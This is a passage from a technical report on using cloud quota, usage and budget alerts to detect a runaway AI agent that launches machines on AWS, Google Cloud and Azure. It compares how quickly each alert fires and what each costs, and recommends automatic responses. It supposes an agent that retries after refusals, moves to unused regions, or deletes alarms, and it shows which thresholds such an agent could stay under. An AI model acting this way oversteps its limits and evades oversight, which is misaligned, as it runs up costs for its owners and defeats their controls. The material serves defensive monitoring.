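| Coverage | EC2 and some other services | Some quotas | Compute Engine and others, but not Cloud SQL or App Engine | Up-to-date figures for virtual machines only |

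Customers have to turn on all four. CloudWatch is AWS's monitoring service, and EC2 was among the first services whose usage it could compare with a quota, according to AWS (2019). AWS's *Visualizing your service quotas and setting alarms* explains how to create an alarm:

1. Select the usage figure for a resource, here called m1.
2. Enter the formula m1/SERVICE_QUOTA(m1)*100, which gives usage as a percentage of the applied quota.
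3. Set the alarm to fire when the result is greater than 80, and choose who receives the notification.

AWS also has a shorter form for creating an alarm on its quota page, but *Service Quotas and Amazon CloudWatch alarms* says that customers must add the notification separately. Without it, nobody is notified when the alarm goes off. The one-minute interval is AWS's general figure for usage data, so operators may want to launch a test machine to see how quickly the vCPU count changes.

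The alarm can be in a separate monitoring account, where an agent with permission to delete alarms in its own account can't remove it.

AWS (2025) introduced its usage notifications on 7 October 2025, at no extra cost, in all its commercial regions. They appear in AWS's health dashboard, and customers can also receive them by email or in Slack. Wittig tested them in January 2026 and found that they covered only three DynamoDB quotas. AWS also repeated each notification every 24 hours, which could lead people to ignore them. Wittig sells a competing monitoring product, but anyone can check the list of covered quotas in AWS's console.

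On Google Cloud, a customer can choose "Create usage alert" beside a quota and receive the alert by, for example, email or text message. These alerts work only for quotas that apply to a single project. They also don't cover Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service, so an agent creating databases could go unnoticed.

It is less clear how fresh Google's figures are. Google Cloud's *Chart and monitor quota metrics* treats allocation usage as a daily measurement, but Coop, which monitors 300 projects, received new figures every 5 to 15 minutes, with gaps. One of Google's examples sends an alert only after usage has stayed above the threshold for 1,440 minutes, whereas Coop set this waiting time to zero. An operator who copies Google's setting will get the warning at least a day late, however fresh the data is.

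Coop built its system after a quota on network routes filled up in May 2026. Google Cloud dropped some routes without an alert, and a couple of production services went down. A general alert on Google's standard quota data would have missed this, because more than 370 quota measurements across 28 services need their own queries. Processor quotas are in the standard data, so a general alert covers ordinary machines.

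Azure customers create an alert rule by selecting a quota in the portal, and one rule can cover several quotas and regions. The rule reads usage through its own identity, which needs the Reader role. According to *Azure Quota Alerts (Preview)* (rmmartins, 2025), the feature had been available since late 2024, but many startups weren't using it. Microsoft's *Monitoring & alerting guide* recommends combining quota alerts with budget alerts, and gives 70%, 85% and 95% as example thresholds.

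### Counting refused requests

Google Cloud publishes a metric for requests refused over quota, and its example alert fires if any service has a quota error within a one-minute window. AWS's ThrottleCount metric counts requests that arrived too fast, so it won't show that the vCPU quota is full. Operators can find requests refused for that reason by searching CloudTrail for the VcpuLimitExceeded error. Azure's activity log records failed attempts to create machines.

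### One 48-vCPU machine every five minutes

Suppose an agent on an empty account starts a 48-vCPU machine every five minutes and keeps trying after AWS refuses. At the m7i price used earlier, each machine costs $2.42 an hour. The agent would fill a quota of 240 vCPUs with five machines after 20 minutes, or a quota of 1,152 vCPUs with 24 machines after 1 hour 55 minutes.

Until the quota is full, the total spent after k five-minute intervals is

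spent = hourly price × 1/12 × k(k + 1)/2

After 95 minutes, k is 19 and total spending is $38.30. Spending grows roughly with the square of the time, so halving the delay cuts the loss to about a quarter. Once the quota is full, spending stays at $12.10 or $58.06 an hour.

The table shows when each signal would fire if launch records and refusals took five minutes to arrive, CloudWatch data took one minute, and billing data took a day.

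| Signal | Quota of 240: time | Spent | Quota of 1,152: time | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use in an unused region (CloudWatch) | 1 min | $0.04 | 1 min | $0.04 |
| Record of the first launch | 5 min | $0.20 | 5 min | $0.20 |
| More than 100 vCPUs added in an hour (CloudWatch) | 11 min | $0.73 | 11 min | $0.73 |
| Use above 80% (CloudWatch) | 21 min | $2.22 | 1 h 36 min | $39 |
| Use above 80%, checked every 15 minutes, at the latest | 35 min | $5.04 | 1 h 50 min | $51 |
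| Third refusal | 40 min | $6.05 | 2 h 15 min | $75 |
| AWS's 80% notification | 1 h 20 min to 3 h 20 min | $14–$38 | 2 h 35 min to 4 h 35 min | $94–$210 |
| Alert on a $50 budget | 28 h 18 min | $340 | 25 h 49 min | $1,443 |

The budget alert could come sooner, but even if AWS updated the budget eight hours after the first launch, with no lag in the data, the agent would already have spent $95 under the smaller quota or $409 under the larger one.

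With a quota of 240, even AWS's slow notification arrives before the agent has spent $40. The same delay matters much more with expensive machines. Ten eight-H100 machines together cost $550 an hour, so a three-hour delay costs the owner about $1,650.

### Why 80% is a poor threshold

One 4-vCPU machine uses exactly 80% of a new AWS account's 5-vCPU quota. If the alarm fires at 80% or above, that one ordinary server keeps it on permanently. An alarm set up according to AWS's instructions fires only above 80%, and it may never fire, because a second machine with 2 or 4 vCPUs won't fit in the quota.

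A very large quota can delay the alarm or keep it from going off at all. With a quota of 4,032 vCPUs, like the one Cloudsoft found, an agent would have to start 68 of the 48-vCPU machines to pass 80%, which would take more than five and a half hours and cost about $459. An agent that stopped at 60 machines would never set off the alarm, although those machines would cost $3,484 a day.

Automatic quota increases make this worse, since the 80% mark rises with the quota. In auto-adjust mode, AWS also sends no usage notification until usage reaches 95% of the quota.

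### Alarms that don't depend on a percentage

An alarm on a fixed number of vCPUs avoids both problems. The two-machine web service described earlier never needs more than 20 vCPUs, so its owner can set an alarm for anything above 20, whether the quota is 240 or 4,032. The owner can also set alarms for growth in usage, activity in normally unused regions, and refused requests.

| Alarm | What it misses | Likely false alarm |
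|---|---|---|
| More than 100 vCPUs added in an hour | An agent that leaves one small machine running each day | A large deployment or a busy day |
| Any use in an unused region | Everything in the usual region | Recovery from an outage |
| Three refusals in 15 minutes | Everything before the quota is full | A colleague who keeps trying to launch a machine |

The alarm for unused regions is probably the most useful for the effort. It should almost never fire by mistake, and it detects an agent that responds to a full quota by moving to an unused region. The growth alarm is harder to set because the right threshold depends on the account's normal work. AWS also offers anomaly detection, which looks for unusual changes in usage and may suit accounts with a regular daily pattern.

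Refused requests come too late to be the main warning on a large quota. They are still useful on a small one, where they may be the only sign that an agent is stuck in a loop.

None of these alarms can detect spending that leaves the vCPU count unchanged, such as AI model calls or a switch from H100s to B200s. The owner needs alerts on request or token counts to detect the model calls, and on launch records to detect the switch.

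### What has to happen after the alarm

AWS's *REL01-BP04 Monitor and manage quotas* (2022) lists an alarm without a response process as a common mistake. The next table uses the quota of 1,152 and starts with the growth alarm, which fires after 11 minutes.

| Response | Machines running when the owner stops them | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| An email that someone reads eight hours later | 24 | $419 |
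| A program withdraws launch permission, and someone stops the machines eight hours later | 3 | $59 |
| A person answers a page within 15 minutes and stops everything | 6 | $3.27 |
| A program withdraws launch permission and stops the machines | 3 | $0.73 |

Withdrawing launch permission is a good automatic response at night. It saves $360 compared with the unread email, and a mistake does little harm because existing machines keep running. On AWS, the program can deny launches by attaching a rule to the agent's role. The agent must not be able to remove the rule, and the program should apply it to every role the agent can use to launch machines, including those that belong to autoscaling groups.

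Stopping the machines saves more but is riskier, since they may be serving customers. It may also fail, because an autoscaling group replaces stopped machines. AWS warns that a budget action to stop them works only alongside a second action that removes permissions.

Some automatic responses to quota alerts would help a runaway agent. For example, Microsoft suggests connecting an alert to a program that requests more quota, which risks creating the growth feedback loop described earlier.

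### The false bills of July 2026

*An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) reports that on 16 July 2026, a customer with $0.19 in AWS charges received an estimate of $2.5 billion. A configuration change caused the wrong estimates by stopping AWS from updating the data it uses to convert usage into charges. Customers' real bills were unaffected, but AWS said some customers may have received false budget and anomaly alerts.

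AWS had a problem with its own alarms too. According to AWS's account, quoted in The Stack (2026), the incident began at 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. Internal alarms detected the error eight minutes later but neither stopped the calculations nor notified engineers, who found out from customers at 12:19 a.m. AWS displayed wrong estimates for about 34 hours in total.

If a company had connected its budget alert to a program that shuts down every machine, the false estimate could have taken its website offline. A rule to ignore absurd amounts would have caught the error at Learning Through Landscapes, a UK firm whose 43-cent hosting bill was estimated at $7.8 billion, according to tbreak (2026). But it would have missed less extreme errors, and The Stack reports that some customers saw increases that were worrying but plausible.

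The error could also have hidden a real runaway agent's spending. AWS paused its estimates while it worked on the problem, according to the status updates in IsDown's *Inaccurate Estimated Billing Data* (2026). Customers whose estimates looked normal kept seeing the old figures, which wouldn't have included new spending.

A second cost-monitoring tool might not have exposed the mistake. DoiT (2026) reported that its own product gave inaccurate cost signals because it used AWS's data. Cloudability expected its figures to take another 24 hours to recover after AWS finished its repairs (*AWS*, 2026).

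Quota usage is a better check because it counts machines without using prices. If a budget alert reports a huge increase but the vCPU count and launch records look normal, a program should page someone and leave the machines running. The increase might still be real if it comes from AI model calls, so the program should also check call and token counts. It can withdraw launch permission after a single alarm, since that is easy to reverse, but it should shut machines down only when a second, independent signal confirms the problem.
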